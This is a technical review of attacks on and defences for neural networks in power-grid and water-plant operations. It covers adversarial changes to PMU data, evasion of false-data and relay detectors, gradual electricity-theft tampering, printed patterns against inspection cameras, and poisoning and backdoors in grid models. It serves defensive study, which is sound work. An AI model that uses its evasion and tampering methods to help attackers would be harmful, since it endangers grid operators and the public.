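| PGD | Yes | At least 84.2% | 57.6% |
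| UAN | No | 99.2% | 62.8% |
| UAP | No | At least 98.6% | 99.2% |

With 25 buses altered, UAP also worked, and accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Keeping the weights secret gave little protection against these four attacks, which still worked when the team calculated them on a substitute model.

Song and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to control about half the buses. If the same share applied to the 179 PMUs in the eastern data, the attacker would need to control about 90 devices spread over a large part of the United States. Half is a rule of thumb, and an attacker who chose the buses carefully might need fewer. The team always altered the first buses on its list because it could not try every combination (there are more than 635 million ways to choose 10 buses from 39).

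An attacker could alter the readings in three ways. An intruder in the control centre could change all of them, but Song and colleagues point out that such an intruder would do better to change the model's answer directly. An attacker could also break into the communication links, which requires obtaining encryption keys or finding an unknown flaw in the encryption. The third way is to disturb the sensors themselves with electromagnetic interference. Researchers have demonstrated this, but it takes considerable skill.

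Attacks such as FGSM are much less credible by this reasoning. The attacker can't calculate the changes until the whole second of voltage data is available, so they have to intercept every bus's data, alter it and send it on without arousing suspicion. Disturbing the sensors wouldn't work, because the readings would already have been sent by the time the attacker knew what to change. A universal pattern avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the grid's present state. The same is true of false data injection against state estimation, which researchers have studied for years, and Song and colleagues therefore rate universal attacks as equally credible.

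Song and colleagues are right about the difference between the two kinds of attack, but the comparison with false data injection is too favourable to universal attacks. Classic false data injection adds errors that satisfy the grid's equations, so the false readings are consistent with each other. The method for calculating a universal pattern doesn't ensure this consistency. The pattern also has to line up with the one-second window of data that the CNN analyses, which begins when a fault clears. An attacker who can't read the voltages would need another way to know when the fault cleared, and timing isn't among the four requirements that Song and colleagues examine.

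The size of the change is another reason for doubt. In a stable case, voltages should return to within about 10% of normal, but the attacker could change them by 20%. A voltage stuck at 0.75 of normal would pass a simple threshold check if the attacker added 0.20. Part of the attack's success may therefore come from false data that would mislead any method, rather than from a weakness specific to the CNN.

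In Song and colleagues' tests, adversarial training with PGD kept accuracy above 80% against both universal attacks, which they consider the most credible, and the network was still 98.6% accurate on ordinary cases. Adversarial training failed against DeepFool when the attacker had the network's weights. A second network, meant to clean inputs before they reached the CNN, failed against universal attacks, and adding it to adversarial training sometimes made the results worse.

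The team's defence is a group of networks that all judge the same input. If they disagree too much, the system sends the case to a human expert. A group of 40 networks flagged 99.2% of the altered inputs and no more than 8% of the ordinary ones. The calculation took about 3 milliseconds, but an expert would take far longer, and this CNN is meant to give an answer within seconds of a fault. The attacks in this test were calculated against a single network, so an attacker who targeted the whole group might do better.

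### Newer models

Later work on the same problem has turned to transformers. *QSTAformer* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a transformer in which a simulated quantum circuit replaces part of one layer. The model also judged voltage stability on a simulated 39-bus grid, but the changes to its inputs were much smaller, between 0.01 and 0.05. Before any defence was added, the two gradient-based attacks eventually made the model wrong almost every time. A third attack cut its accuracy to about 20% when the attacker had only partial knowledge.

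Li and colleagues say these changes fall within the normal error of PMUs under the relevant IEEE standard. But that standard's basic limit in steady conditions is a total error of 1%, so only the smallest change clearly fits. If changes that small do work, physical checks would protect against them much less than against changes of 0.2.

After adversarial training, the model was 95.4% accurate on average under the three attacks and 99.9% accurate on ordinary inputs. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell much less than Tian and colleagues found. But Li and colleagues mixed altered and clean samples before dividing them into training and test sets, so the model had trained on altered samples very similar to those in its test. They don't describe running a new attack against the retrained model.

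The labels also add some uncertainty. Of the 2,040 original simulations, 1,150 were neither clearly stable nor clearly unstable, and a clustering method assigned their labels. A generative network then expanded the set to 10,000. The model's near-perfect accuracy therefore partly measures how well it reproduced the clustering method's labels. The experiment shows that replacing a CNN with a transformer doesn't remove the vulnerability, but the quantum part ran only in simulation, so it provides little evidence about equipment that a utility could buy.

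### Deceiving a camera

An attacker who wants to mislead an inspection camera doesn't need live readings, because anyone can photograph a tower from the road and work out a misleading pattern at home. Song and colleagues make this point about driving, where researchers have misled Tesla Autopilot's lane detection by putting stickers on the road. They could plan the attack because the camera's view was predictable.

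A physical pattern is harder to make effective than a change to an image file. In a file, an attacker can alter every pixel slightly. A sticker or painted pattern covers only part of the scene, so its changes have to be much stronger, and they have to survive printing, shadows, rain, a new camera angle and the software's resizing of the picture. Vieira e Silva and colleagues' inspection protocol calls for at least four close photographs of each insulator. If a pattern had an 80% chance of hiding a crack in each photograph, and the results were independent, it would hide the crack in all four 41% of the time. Real results wouldn't be fully independent, so the figure could be higher.

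Instead of hiding the crack, the pattern could stop the component detector from finding the insulator, so that the defect classifier never received an image of it. A pattern could also make the detector report objects that aren't there, which would waste reviewers' time and might lead them to miss real alarms.

The farther away an aerial camera is, the larger a printed pattern generally has to be to mislead a detector. A pattern 10 centimetres wide is 50 pixels wide in a close drone photograph with 2-millimetre pixels. It is two pixels wide in an image from a higher aircraft with 5-centimetre pixels, and less than one pixel wide in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. Misleading the higher cameras would take a pattern the size of a tarpaulin, which people on the ground would notice. LiDAR surveys of tree clearance are even harder to fool with a printed pattern because they measure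 distance rather than colour.

Someone who can climb a transmission tower to attach a pattern could also damage the tower directly, for example by loosening a bolt, so they may have little reason to use the pattern. The attack makes more sense on street-level poles, or for someone who wants to hide existing damage, such as a contractor who hasn't done a repair.

Sánchez and colleagues' review, which includes only one image-recognition paper, suggests that there is little evidence on grid inspection compared with electrical measurements. A realistic test would put printed patterns on real insulators on an out-of-service line and photograph them from a drone on different days. The testers would not have the model's weights, and they would count how many damaged parts went undetected through the whole process, including human review.

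Someone who already has access to the image files can more simply replace the photograph of the cracked insulator with last year's picture of the same insulator intact. This works on any model and on people. It is also safer for the attacker than an adversarial example, because any auditor who opens an adversarial image can still see the crack. Auditors may still detect the replacement if it exactly matches a picture in the archive, or if its shadows are wrong for the time of day.

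The equivalent attack on a fire camera is to replay old video. If an intruder feeds in yesterday's clear sky, the smoke detector correctly reports no smoke in the pictures it receives, so a more robust network wouldn't help. Digital signatures help only if they cover the time as well as the picture, because an old picture's signature remains valid. A second camera with a view of the same hillside would also help, since the intruder would have to replay both feeds. Many fire-camera networks already have overlapping views to locate smoke, and software could compare them to check whether one camera shows clouds, haze or a sunset that the other doesn't.

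## Models that look for intruders, false data and electricity theft

Some CNNs are security controls that look for false measurements, intruders in a control system or customers who have tampered with their meters. A customer who steals electricity gains every month that the utility's model misses the theft, whereas an inspection model's failure to spot a cracked insulator is usually an accident that benefits nobody. People who know that a utility uses a model to catch them have a reason to evade it, so its score on past attacks is a poor guide to how well it will detect the next one.

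### Two meters that agree

Grid operators could detect false readings long before they had neural networks. After state estimation, the *bad-data test* measures the *residual*, the gap between each reading and its estimate.

Suppose a line carries 50 megawatts and has a meter at each end, with a typical error of 1 megawatt. Ignoring losses, the two meters should agree, so the best estimate is their average. The test adds up the squared differences between the readings and this average, and raises an alarm if the total is above a limit. A limit of 6.63 would give a false alarm on 1% of readings that have only normal meter error.

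| Readings (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Sum of squared residuals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5 and 49.5 (honest) | 50 | 0.5 | Pass |
| 60 and 50 (one false) | 55 | 50 | Alarm |
| 60 and 60 (both false) | 60 | 0 | Pass |

The test detects one false reading but not two that agree. On a real grid, the extra 10 megawatts would also have to go somewhere after reaching the substation, so the attacker would have to alter the meters there too, until all the readings matched a possible state of the grid.

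Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for any number of meters. They write the readings as z = Hx + e, where x is the grid's true state, e is the measurement error and H is a table of numbers that depends on how the lines connect and on their impedances. The test raises an alarm if the length of the residual, z − Hx̂, exceeds a limit, where x̂ is the estimated state. If an attacker adds false data of the form Hc, the estimate moves by exactly c, and the residual becomes z + Hc − H(x̂ + c), which equals z − Hx̂. Readings that would have passed the test before therefore still pass, however large c is.

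The attacker needs to know H and control the right meters. On a simulated 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters could construct consistent false data about 60% of the time. An attacker who could choose the meters needed far fewer, and ten were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen part of the estimated state. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements are demanding because utilities guard their meters and grid data, but they note that maps and satellite photographs reveal part of the layout. They also used a simplified, linear model of the grid. False data calculated from that model would leave some residual in an estimator that used the full nonlinear equations.

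### What a learned detector adds

The bad-data test checks whether the readings agree with each other. A learned detector can also check whether the state they describe is likely. If a line usually carries 30 megawatts at four in the morning, two meters that both read 60 are consistent but unusual. But a storm or a power station outage can also produce an unusual state, so the detector can raise an alarm when every reading is accurate.

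Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, trained a detector on 30,000 snapshots of a simulated 118-bus grid, each with 186 readings. Half the snapshots contained false data that satisfied the grid's equations, so the bad-data test could not have distinguished them from genuine ones. The false data averaged about 5% of the size of the genuine readings. The detector, a fully connected network without convolution, detected 98.6% of the false snapshots. Other researchers have used CNNs for the same task.

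Its overall accuracy was 98.9%, which implies that it raised a false alarm on about 0.8% of the unaltered snapshots. If a control room ran the detector on a new snapshot every four seconds, it would get roughly 170 false alarms a day. An operator would have to require several alarms in a row or raise the threshold, and either change would make it easier for an attack to go undetected.

### Getting past both tests

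An attacker who borrows a method from image recognition without adapting it will probably fail. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a comparison in which FGSM, the one-step gradient method, quickly fooled an image classifier but had little success against a detector of false grid data. Larger changes raised the residual enough to trigger the bad-data test before the attack on the detector began to work. FGSM ignores the grid's equations, so the altered readings no longer agree with one another.

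Li and colleagues therefore restricted their attack to changes that satisfy the equations. Their attacker knew the network's weights and H, and controlled 75 to 90 of the 186 readings. The network's recall fell from 98.6% to between 0.9% and 18.9%. The bad-data test made the attack harder by requiring knowledge of H and control of so many readings, but it did not stop an attacker who had both.

Changing false data to evade a detector can make the data less useful to the attacker. The crudest method is to shrink the false data, but this also shrinks the error in the operator's estimate of the grid's state. Calculated changes work better, but they alter the error the attacker wanted. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that attacks with a higher success rate generally preserved less of their intended effect.

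In the successful attacks reported by Li and colleagues, the extra change made to evade the network was, on average, between about half the size of the total false data and nearly as large as it. An attacker who wanted to shift one price by a precise amount would have lost much of that precision. But the total false data remained large, so this trade-off between evasion and precision is weak protection against a saboteur, who might not care which parts of the operator's picture were wrong as long as it was badly wrong.

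The four scenarios differed in which readings the attacker controlled. Adversarial training raised recall under attack to between 43% and 69% in three of them, but to no more than 15% in the fourth. It also took about 650 seconds instead of 10, because each attack example used in training had to satisfy the grid's equations. Li and colleagues propose inserting zeros at random positions among the readings, so that an attacker can't predict which weight will multiply which reading. They report that this greatly reduced the attacks' effect.

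Keeping a detector's weights secret may not protect it. *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who created false data using only local measurements, the local grid layout and a record of the detector's past outputs, without querying the detector. The detector combined graph networks with a transformer to identify transmission lines that someone had physically disconnected or altered. Of the cases in which it had found every attacked line before the false data was introduced, the false data made it miss at least one line in 74.0% on a 30-bus grid and 46.3% on a 118-bus grid.

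Random changes, with the same limits on size and number, caused a miss in about a quarter of the same cases on both grids, so on the larger grid the calculated changes caused less than twice as many misses as random ones. The detector was also fairly weak before the data were changed, finding every attacked line in only 258 of 1,000 cases on the smaller grid and 408 on the larger. The false data did not have to satisfy the power-flow equations. Ren and colleagues suggest adding a check of those equations, which might expose some of these attacks.

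### Detectors beside a relay

A protective relay has far fewer readings to compare than a control room does. An overcurrent relay trips its breaker when the current exceeds a set limit, so anyone who can send it a false reading above that limit can disconnect a healthy line. Khaw, Abiri Jahromi and colleagues point out that the links between sensors and relays are not encrypted because the messages are so urgent. In *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems* (2024), they tested a convolutional detector meant to compensate for the lack of encryption.

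The detector was an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the original. It learns from data without attacks, so it rebuilds unfamiliar signals less accurately than ordinary ones, and a large error raises an alarm. This detector took windows of 240 samples of electric current. It had to reject currents that no real fault would produce but accept genuine faults, because the relay must still trip for them.

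In simulation, it detected two kinds of attack with 100% precision and recall. One changed the current sensor's settings so that normal current appeared too high, and the other injected large false currents through the substation's network. Both were easy cases because neither imitated the waveform of a real fault.

An attacker with the detector's weights evaded it every time, and the relay still tripped. The attacker started with a fault simulated on a different, much smaller power system and adjusted it until the autoencoder could reconstruct it well. Starting with scaled-up normal current did not work, so the attacker needed a realistic fault, but not one recorded at the target substation. Khaw and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a disgruntled employee, or a contractor who helped to develop or install the detector.

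The trade-off between evasion and damage hardly applies here. The evasive current only has to exceed the relay's limit, and the breaker opens fully whether the current is slightly above the limit or ten times higher.

*Line current differential relays* measure the current at both ends of a line and trip if the two differ too much, because the missing current must be flowing into a fault. The far-end measurement arrives over a communication link, where an attacker might alter it. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays* (Abdelsamie, Maheshwari and colleagues) tested several detectors meant to distinguish such false data from real faults, including CNNs and LSTMs. Small calculated changes to the far-end measurements made the detectors accept the false data as a genuine fault, and the relay tripped. The attack succeeded more than 99.7%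 of the time against some of the models.

Abdelsamie and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Khaw and colleagues had called ineffective in industrial control systems and smart grids. The two findings are probably compatible. FGSM fails in state estimation because the altered readings are inconsistent with hundreds of others, while a differential relay compares only the two ends of one line. Abdelsamie and colleagues report that adversarial training made the detectors much more resistant without making them worse at recognizing real faults.

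### Intruders in a water plant

Water treatment is slower than relay protection and has more sensors to compare. *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2018) uses recordings from SWaT, a small, working six-stage treatment plant that a Singapore university built for security research. The recordings contain 51 sensor readings and pump or valve states for every second of seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks.

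In one attack, the intruders tried to overflow a tank. They held the reported water level at 700 millimetres and kept the inlet valve open for 12 minutes. Each reading was normal by itself, but the level should have been rising with the valve open.

Kravchik and Shabtai trained the CNN on the normal days to predict the next value of every reading from the values before it. They then compared each prediction error with the usual errors for that reading. For example, if the level prediction is off by 2 millimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, an error of 8 millimetres is 6 standard deviations above the average. The software raised an alarm only if the error for at least one reading stayed above a threshold for a minimum time, because a pump that switches on can cause a brief error in normal operation.

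Kravchik and Shabtai say the method detected 32 of the 36 attacks, or 89%. Their results table gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 85.3%, which doesn't match the 89%. The four attacks it consistently missed also failed to affect the plant as intended. A four-layer CNN detected attacks better than an LSTM network 30 times its size.

The scoring was generous in two ways. An alarm counted as a detection even if it came shortly after the attack had ended, while the plant was still recovering. That is reasonable for recognizing that something happened, but an alarm that comes after a tank has overflowed can't prevent the overflow. The researchers also chose the threshold and the minimum time to get the best combination of precision and recall, trying minimum times from 50 to 300 seconds. Only the four attack days contained attacks, so they apparently tuned the alarm on the same attacks they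 used to test it. A plant operator can't do that, because they have to set the threshold before the first attack.

The attackers in SWaT also had no detector to evade. Kravchik and Shabtai call the attacks relatively simple and note that each attack falsified only a few readings. An intruder who knew about the CNN could make the false level rise at the expected rate. But the plant's controller would then close the valve when the reported level got high, so the tank wouldn't overflow. To keep the tank filling, the intruder would have to override the valve and also falsify its reported position and the inflow. The most convincing false readings tend to make the controller act correctly, the same trade-off as in state estimation.

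Khaw and colleagues write that evading a detector in a water system means manipulating most of the sensor readings, which they consider difficult if not impossible. This may be too optimistic when each stage of a plant has its own network, an arrangement that gave Kravchik and Shabtai better results on SWaT than one network for the whole plant. The first stage had only five readings, and an intruder who controlled all of them could replay an hour of normal operation to that stage's network. The networks for later stages might still detect the effects, unless the intruder controlled their readings too.

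### Electricity theft

A customer can steal electricity by bypassing the meter or altering what it records. The utility then has readings that are too low, and must distinguish them from those of a family on holiday or a house with new solar panels.

As in load forecasting, a CNN can take meter readings as an array, with one row per week and one column per day. Honest consumption usually follows a weekly and seasonal pattern, which tampering can break with a sudden drop or an unnaturally flat stretch. The training labels come from inspections, so thieves who haven't been inspected are labelled as honest customers. Their altered readings can teach the model to accept theft, even if no one intended to poison the data.

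The conventional check for electricity theft compares the energy a transformer supplies with the total recorded by customers' meters. Suppose a transformer supplies ten homes and its meter records 10,000 kilowatt-hours in a month. The homes' meters add up to 9,300 and the wires lose about 300 as heat, so 400 are missing. Someone may be stealing electricity, but the totals don't show which home. The CNN can rank the ten homes by how suspicious their readings are, so the two methods complement each other. A utility without a meter on the transformer can use only the ranking.

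A thief can evade a CNN that looks for sudden changes by lowering the recorded use gradually, which requires neither the model's weights nor any mathematics. Someone who lowers it by 2% each month will be paying for 38% less than they use after two years, without any sharp drop. In the first year, they steal much less than someone who halves the reading overnight. A model that also had the weather and the neighbours' consumption might detect the drift, but a family whose children had left home would show a similar decline.

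Slow theft still shows up in the transformer check, because every unrecorded kilowatt-hour adds to the gap between the energy the transformer supplies and the total its customers' meters record, however carefully the thief shapes the readings. To close the gap, the thief would have to raise a neighbour's reading by the same amount, and the neighbour would get the bill and might complain.

Khaw and colleagues cite studies that attacked deep-learning theft detectors with calculated changes. Such attacks usually depend on obtaining the model or a good copy of it. A single customer can learn little about the utility's model except whether an inspector visits. Someone who sells tampered meters to hundreds of customers can learn more, because each customer who escapes inspection provides a little information about which patterns the model accepts.

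### Why both tests should stay

A utility that installs a learned detector still has reason to keep the bad-data test, even though the detector catches falsifications that the test can't. The test limits what an attacker can do to the detector. Without it, attackers would no longer have to know H, control enough meters to keep the readings consistent, or give up part of the error they wanted. They could change each reading in whatever direction misled the network most, as in attacks on image recognition. The test also needs no training data, and engineers can calculate its false-alarm rate in advance if the meters' errors follow the expected distribution.

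Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that attackers can study a fixed detector for months, and they favour changing the target. One proposal is to make small changes to the reactance of some lines, so that an attacker's copy of H goes out of date. False data calculated from the old H then leave a residual, which the operator will find only if the bad-data test is still running. Under the same proposal, several different detectors vote, because changes calculated to evade one often fail against another.

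A relay could itself check whether its current and voltage readings are physically consistent. A short circuit that multiplies the current normally pulls down the voltage nearby, so a huge current reading alongside a normal voltage is suspicious. To pass this check, an attacker who falsified the current would have to falsify the voltage as well.

Running two tests means more false alarms. If each test independently raises one on 1% of genuine snapshots, about 2% of those snapshots will trigger at least one. How the operator responds to an alarm matters more than the extra percentage point. When the bad-data test finds a faulty meter, the software can discard the reading and recalculate, because the other readings show what it should have been. A learned detector usually offers no such evidence, and attackers can provoke its alarms. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the share of intact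 lines that the detector wrongly reported as attacked rose from 5% to 50% on the smaller grid. If an operator let the detector discard readings automatically, attackers could use it to remove genuine ones.

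## Tampered training data, model files and devices

An attacker could tamper with a model before the utility starts using it, or steal a copy. Falsifying a voltage reading, by contrast, changes the model's input but not the model itself. These attacks also differ in when their effects appear.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples or their labels | After the next training, on ordinary inputs |
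| Backdoor | Training examples, or the weights directly | Only when an input contains the trigger |
| Malicious model file | Program code stored alongside the weights | When someone opens the file |
| Model theft | Nothing; the attacker copies the model | When the attacker uses the copy |

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which makes a model worse in general, from targeted poisoning, which causes particular mistakes. An attacker could do the first by swapping labels at random and the second by labelling one manufacturer's cracked insulators as intact.

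A malicious model file resembles an ordinary computer virus. Some common formats for saving a model can hold program instructions as well as weights, and the computer runs those instructions when someone loads the file. The harm can therefore start before the model processes any photographs. Formats that store only numbers and their layout remove this risk, but they don't protect against a backdoor, because it consists of ordinary weights.

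### Where an inspection model comes from

Developers of infrastructure models depend heavily on outsiders because examples of defects are scarce. Stewart and colleagues point out that a utility with a dozen recorded transformer failures may need artificial examples or transfer learning to train a model to predict them. They also cite an estimate that preparing data can take up to 80% of model development time, which gives developers a good reason to pay others to label it.

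Suppose a vendor builds a model that finds cracked insulators, and a utility runs it on a computer aboard a drone. The table follows the model from its initial weights to the corrections that crews send back.

| Link | Supplier | Who could verify it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | A public download site | The vendor | Compare the file's hash with the publisher's; use a numbers-only format |
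| Shared defect photographs | A university or another utility | The vendor | A provenance record of each picture's source and later changes |
| Labels | An outside firm | The utility's inspectors | Independent relabelling of a sample |
| Training code | The vendor and the authors of its software libraries | The vendor, and the utility if it has a list of the parts | A software bill of materials |
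| Finished model and updates | The vendor | The utility | A signature check, then a test on held-out photographs |
| Drone and onboard computer | The manufacturer | An independent laboratory, in part | Signed firmware; no connection to the control network |
| Field corrections | The utility's crews | The utility | Review before retraining |

A *hash* is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight changes the hash. A digital signature also shows who issued the file. A *software bill of materials* lists every component and its version, so a utility can quickly check whether its model used a library that was found to be tampered with. None of these shows whether the original publisher was honest and careful.

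The utility needs the vendor's records to check most of these links. Stewart and colleagues note that the vendor may in turn depend on software integrators and the developers of the underlying model. A utility is more likely to get the vendor's records if it asks for them before signing the contract.

A small number of false labels is hard to find by sampling. Suppose someone at the labelling firm marks 40 damaged parts as sound. In a collection the size of InsPLAD, that is 0.14% of the 28,933 labelled components but 10% of the 402 defective ones. An inspector who checks 150 labels at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one of the 40. For a 95% chance, the inspector would need to check more than 2,000. It would be cheaper to train a second model on another firm's labels and have the inspector look at the pictures on which the two models disagree.

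Mistaken corrections from field crews can do similar damage without an attacker. A crew that visits a tower in fog may miss a crack and report no damage, and retraining on that report then teaches the model that this kind of crack is harmless. Sánchez and colleagues point out that an attacker can also poison a model after installation if the model keeps adjusting its weights in use.

A utility can limit this by testing every update on a few hundred photographs of confirmed defects that are kept out of training. If recall on those photographs falls from 95% to 85%, the utility can keep the previous version while it finds out why. The utility has to keep the photographs from the vendor, which might otherwise train on them.

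### The drone and its computer

The utility knows the least about the device. A drone's firmware controls the camera, storage and radio, and the manufacturer may be able to change the firmware remotely. Stewart and colleagues list software or hardware from foreign entities as a risk because it could contain malicious code or leave the utility dependent on the supplier. The specialized chips that run the models also have their own security problems and supply chains.

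Restrictions on foreign-made drones address the manufacturer's control over firmware, spare parts and data, but they don't establish where the model came from. A domestic drone can carry a network built on weights from anywhere, and a utility can analyze a foreign drone's photographs with a model it trained itself. A utility therefore needs separate records for the aircraft, the onboard computer and the model.

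An independent laboratory can record what a drone transmits and compare its firmware with the signed version. These checks would expose a drone that regularly sends pictures to an unknown server, but not one that does so only after a particular command. Transferring pictures by memory card and keeping the drone's radio link off company networks limit the damage in both cases.

With remote updates, a vendor can repair a flaw overnight, but it can also send a faulty or tampered model to every customer just as quickly. The utility can install an update on one drone first and keep the last version that worked. It will also need that version if the vendor goes out of business, a problem that Stewart and colleagues say has already arisen with other digital grid equipment.

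### How a backdoor survives testing

Suppose a model calculates a score of 4·c − 2 − 9·t for each insulator and reports a crack if the score is above zero. Here c is 1 if the photograph shows a crack, and t is 1 if a blue tag hangs from the tower. Both are 0 otherwise.

| Photograph | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, no tag | −2 | Intact |
| Cracked, no tag | 2 | Cracked |
| Cracked, with tag | −7 | Intact |

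In every photograph without a tag, t is zero, so the model gives the same answer whether the last weight is −9 or 0. A utility could test it on a million untagged photographs without finding the backdoor. A real network has no separate weight for blue tags, so a backdoor may slightly change its other answers, but the change can be too small to raise suspicion.

The −9 comes from training. If some training pictures of tagged, cracked insulators are labeled "intact", gradient descent can reduce the error on them by making the tag count strongly against a crack, without changing how the model treats untagged pictures.

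Researchers therefore test such models both with and without the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) added a white square of 3 by 3 pixels to the corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and gave those images the same false label. It then measured accuracy separately on clean images and on test images with the square. A utility can easily test a model on clean images, but it can't run the second test without knowing the trigger.

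An attacker can choose a trigger more freely than they can design an adversarial sticker, because the model learns to respond to the trigger. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes a road-sign model that read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit of 100 km/h. The same review describes a backdoored segmentation network that still produced accurate maps from clean aerial images.

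Object detectors can also have backdoors. *BadDet* (2022) demonstrated four kinds. A trigger could make a nearby object disappear from the results, create an object that wasn't there, or change the class of one object or of every object in the picture. For a utility, the most serious is probably the one that makes an insulator disappear, because any crack in it would also be missed.

*DETOUR* (2026) reports triggers that an attacker can print and that work anywhere in the picture, at different sizes and viewing angles. An attack on drone inspection would need all of these properties, but neither *BadDet* nor *DETOUR* tested grid equipment.

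### Experiments on grid models

Research on poisoned grid models lags behind research on altered inputs. In their 2024 review, *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the gap to an assumption that training is secure. That assumption is doubtful for a model with as many suppliers as the one above.

For a 2026 dissertation in Karlsruhe, Sánchez and colleagues poisoned two models without using a trigger. The first was a CNN that classified the same synthetic power-quality signals that Tian and colleagues had used. They added noise to selected samples in the training signals so that the retrained network would label disturbances as normal. They did the same to a model built to detect attacks in a substation's messages about current and voltage.

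In three other experiments, researchers planted backdoors. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) tested models that locate faults, including a CNN. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, attacked a model that matches grid measurements with written descriptions of faults. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, attacked a transformer that forecasts local wind and solar output.

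| Model | Training data altered | Ordinary performance | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-quality CNN (Sánchez and colleagues) | 43 of the 640 samples in a signal | Accuracy 98.2% before, 97.1% after | Disturbances labelled normal rose from 26 to 276 |
| Substation message model (Sánchez and colleagues) | 8 features per message | Accuracy 99.5% before, 99.0% after | Attacks labelled normal rose from 81 to 197 |
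| Fault-location CNN (*Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks*) | Up to 10% of examples | Accuracy about the same | More faults assigned to the attacker's chosen location |
| Fault detector (Jean and Kuniyilh) | 10% to 40% of examples | Accuracy 87% before, 84% after | Lower F1 scores for faults with the trigger |
| Wind and solar forecaster (Chen and colleagues) | Total share not stated | Average error 4% to 6% larger on three of four grids | Extra operating cost rose from 1.3% to 18.5% |

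The CNN result of 276 errors is less reliable than it looks because it is an average with a spread of ±372, so some attempts may have achieved very little. When Sánchez and colleagues altered only 15 samples per signal, the attack was weaker but much more consistent. Errors rose to 96, with a spread of ±38, and accuracy was 97.7%. If the team tested on a fifth of Tian and colleagues' 255,000 signals, 276 errors would be only about 0.6% of the disturbances in the test.

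A cruder attack, which added noise to 160 randomly chosen samples, caused 1,063 of the targeted errors, but it also cut accuracy to 69%, which ordinary testing would have detected and no utility would accept. The attack on the substation message model had steadier results than the one on the CNN, with a spread of only ±9. The same method failed completely against a model for another type of substation message, and that model never labelled an attack as normal.

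Jean and Kuniyilh's attack has the unusual advantage that checking the labels won't reveal it, because the attacker adds the trigger to examples of normal operation and leaves their labels correct. But the detector was already wrong 13% of the time, and an attacker would need considerable access to alter a tenth of the training data. The attack in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks* succeeded against the CNN with only 1% of the examples poisoned. It worked much more often as the trigger covered more measurements, while normal accuracy hardly changed.

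Chen and colleagues simulated the false forecast's effects on a grid. In one case, the model predicted too much solar power, so the battery didn't store enough energy for the evening. The operator had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt electric car charging. The extra cost in the table is measured against the cheapest possible schedule for generation and batteries.

The harm was mostly financial. In the most complex task, voltages were outside their permitted range 0.48% of the time, compared with 0.14% for a clean model. The transformer and capacitor settings in the detailed case didn't change. But when the team assumed the operator couldn't limit car charging, the optimization software found no workable schedule.

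Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who has no access to the forecasting model's design or training, but their method trains the forecaster and the trigger generator together. Their results therefore fit a dishonest forecasting supplier better than an outsider who inserts false records into a database.

Two anomaly detectors did no better than guessing at spotting the poisoned data. Earlier attack methods had left obvious clues, such as solar power at night, but this one left almost none. A provenance record could still help, provided the attacker didn't control the source. If the utility compared its training data with the original meter records, it would find the changes however plausible they looked.

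### Learning from many homes

Customers may not want to share detailed records of their electricity use. *Federated learning* lets a utility train a load-forecasting model without collecting those records. Each home trains a copy of the model on its own readings and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them.

Averaging the homes' reports can give one dishonest home too much influence. Suppose 99 homes each report that a weight should rise by 0.1, and one reports that it should fall by 50. The average is (99 × 0.1 − 50)/100, or about −0.40, so the weight moves the wrong way. Taking the median instead gives +0.1, and capping each home's change at 0.2 in either direction before averaging gives about +0.097. Both defences weaken as the attacker controls more homes, and they can also suppress a genuine change in an unusual home.

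In their review, Agah and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which some participants sent poisoned changes to an LSTM forecasting model. The experimenters proposed grouping similar changes to find the suspicious ones. The review omits how many participants were dishonest and how much the forecasts worsened, so it is evidence that the weakness exists but not of how large it is. Agah and colleagues also report that an earlier attack on centrally trained load forecasts succeeded, even with detectors in place, by changing past loads, past temperatures or both.

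### Copied models and exposed pictures

An attacker can steal a model by copying its file or by sending it many inputs and learning from the outputs. The earlier linear model, for example, has 1,000 weights, one for each voltage sample. If it returns its exact score, an attacker can send a signal in which the first sample is 1 and the rest are 0, and the score is the first weight. Repeating this for every sample reveals the whole model in 1,000 queries.

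Copying a CNN takes more queries and usually produces only an approximation, though that may be enough for planning an attack on the original. A utility can slow copying by limiting queries and returning only a label, but without a score, an engineer can't tell a borderline case from a clear one. The utility may also detect copying from its query logs, since someone copying a model tends to send stranger inputs than an inspector does.

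Encryption and access controls help keep intruders from reading the model file, and an intruder who does read it still has to get the contents out. Sánchez and colleagues also showed how to hide a model's secrets inside images made from network traffic. Checking outgoing files only for recognizable model formats would miss these images, so a utility would also need to ask why a detection system is sending images at all.

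The inspection photographs can be more sensitive than the model. A typical set shows each tower's number plate, fittings and often its coordinates. The list of results shows which parts are damaged, and a saboteur could use it without knowing anything about neural networks.

Before sending pictures to an outside labeller, the utility can crop them to individual components and remove the coordinates and number plates. It can keep each location in its own provenance record under a random number. The labeller can still recognize a crack, although someone who knows the area might identify a tower from the background.

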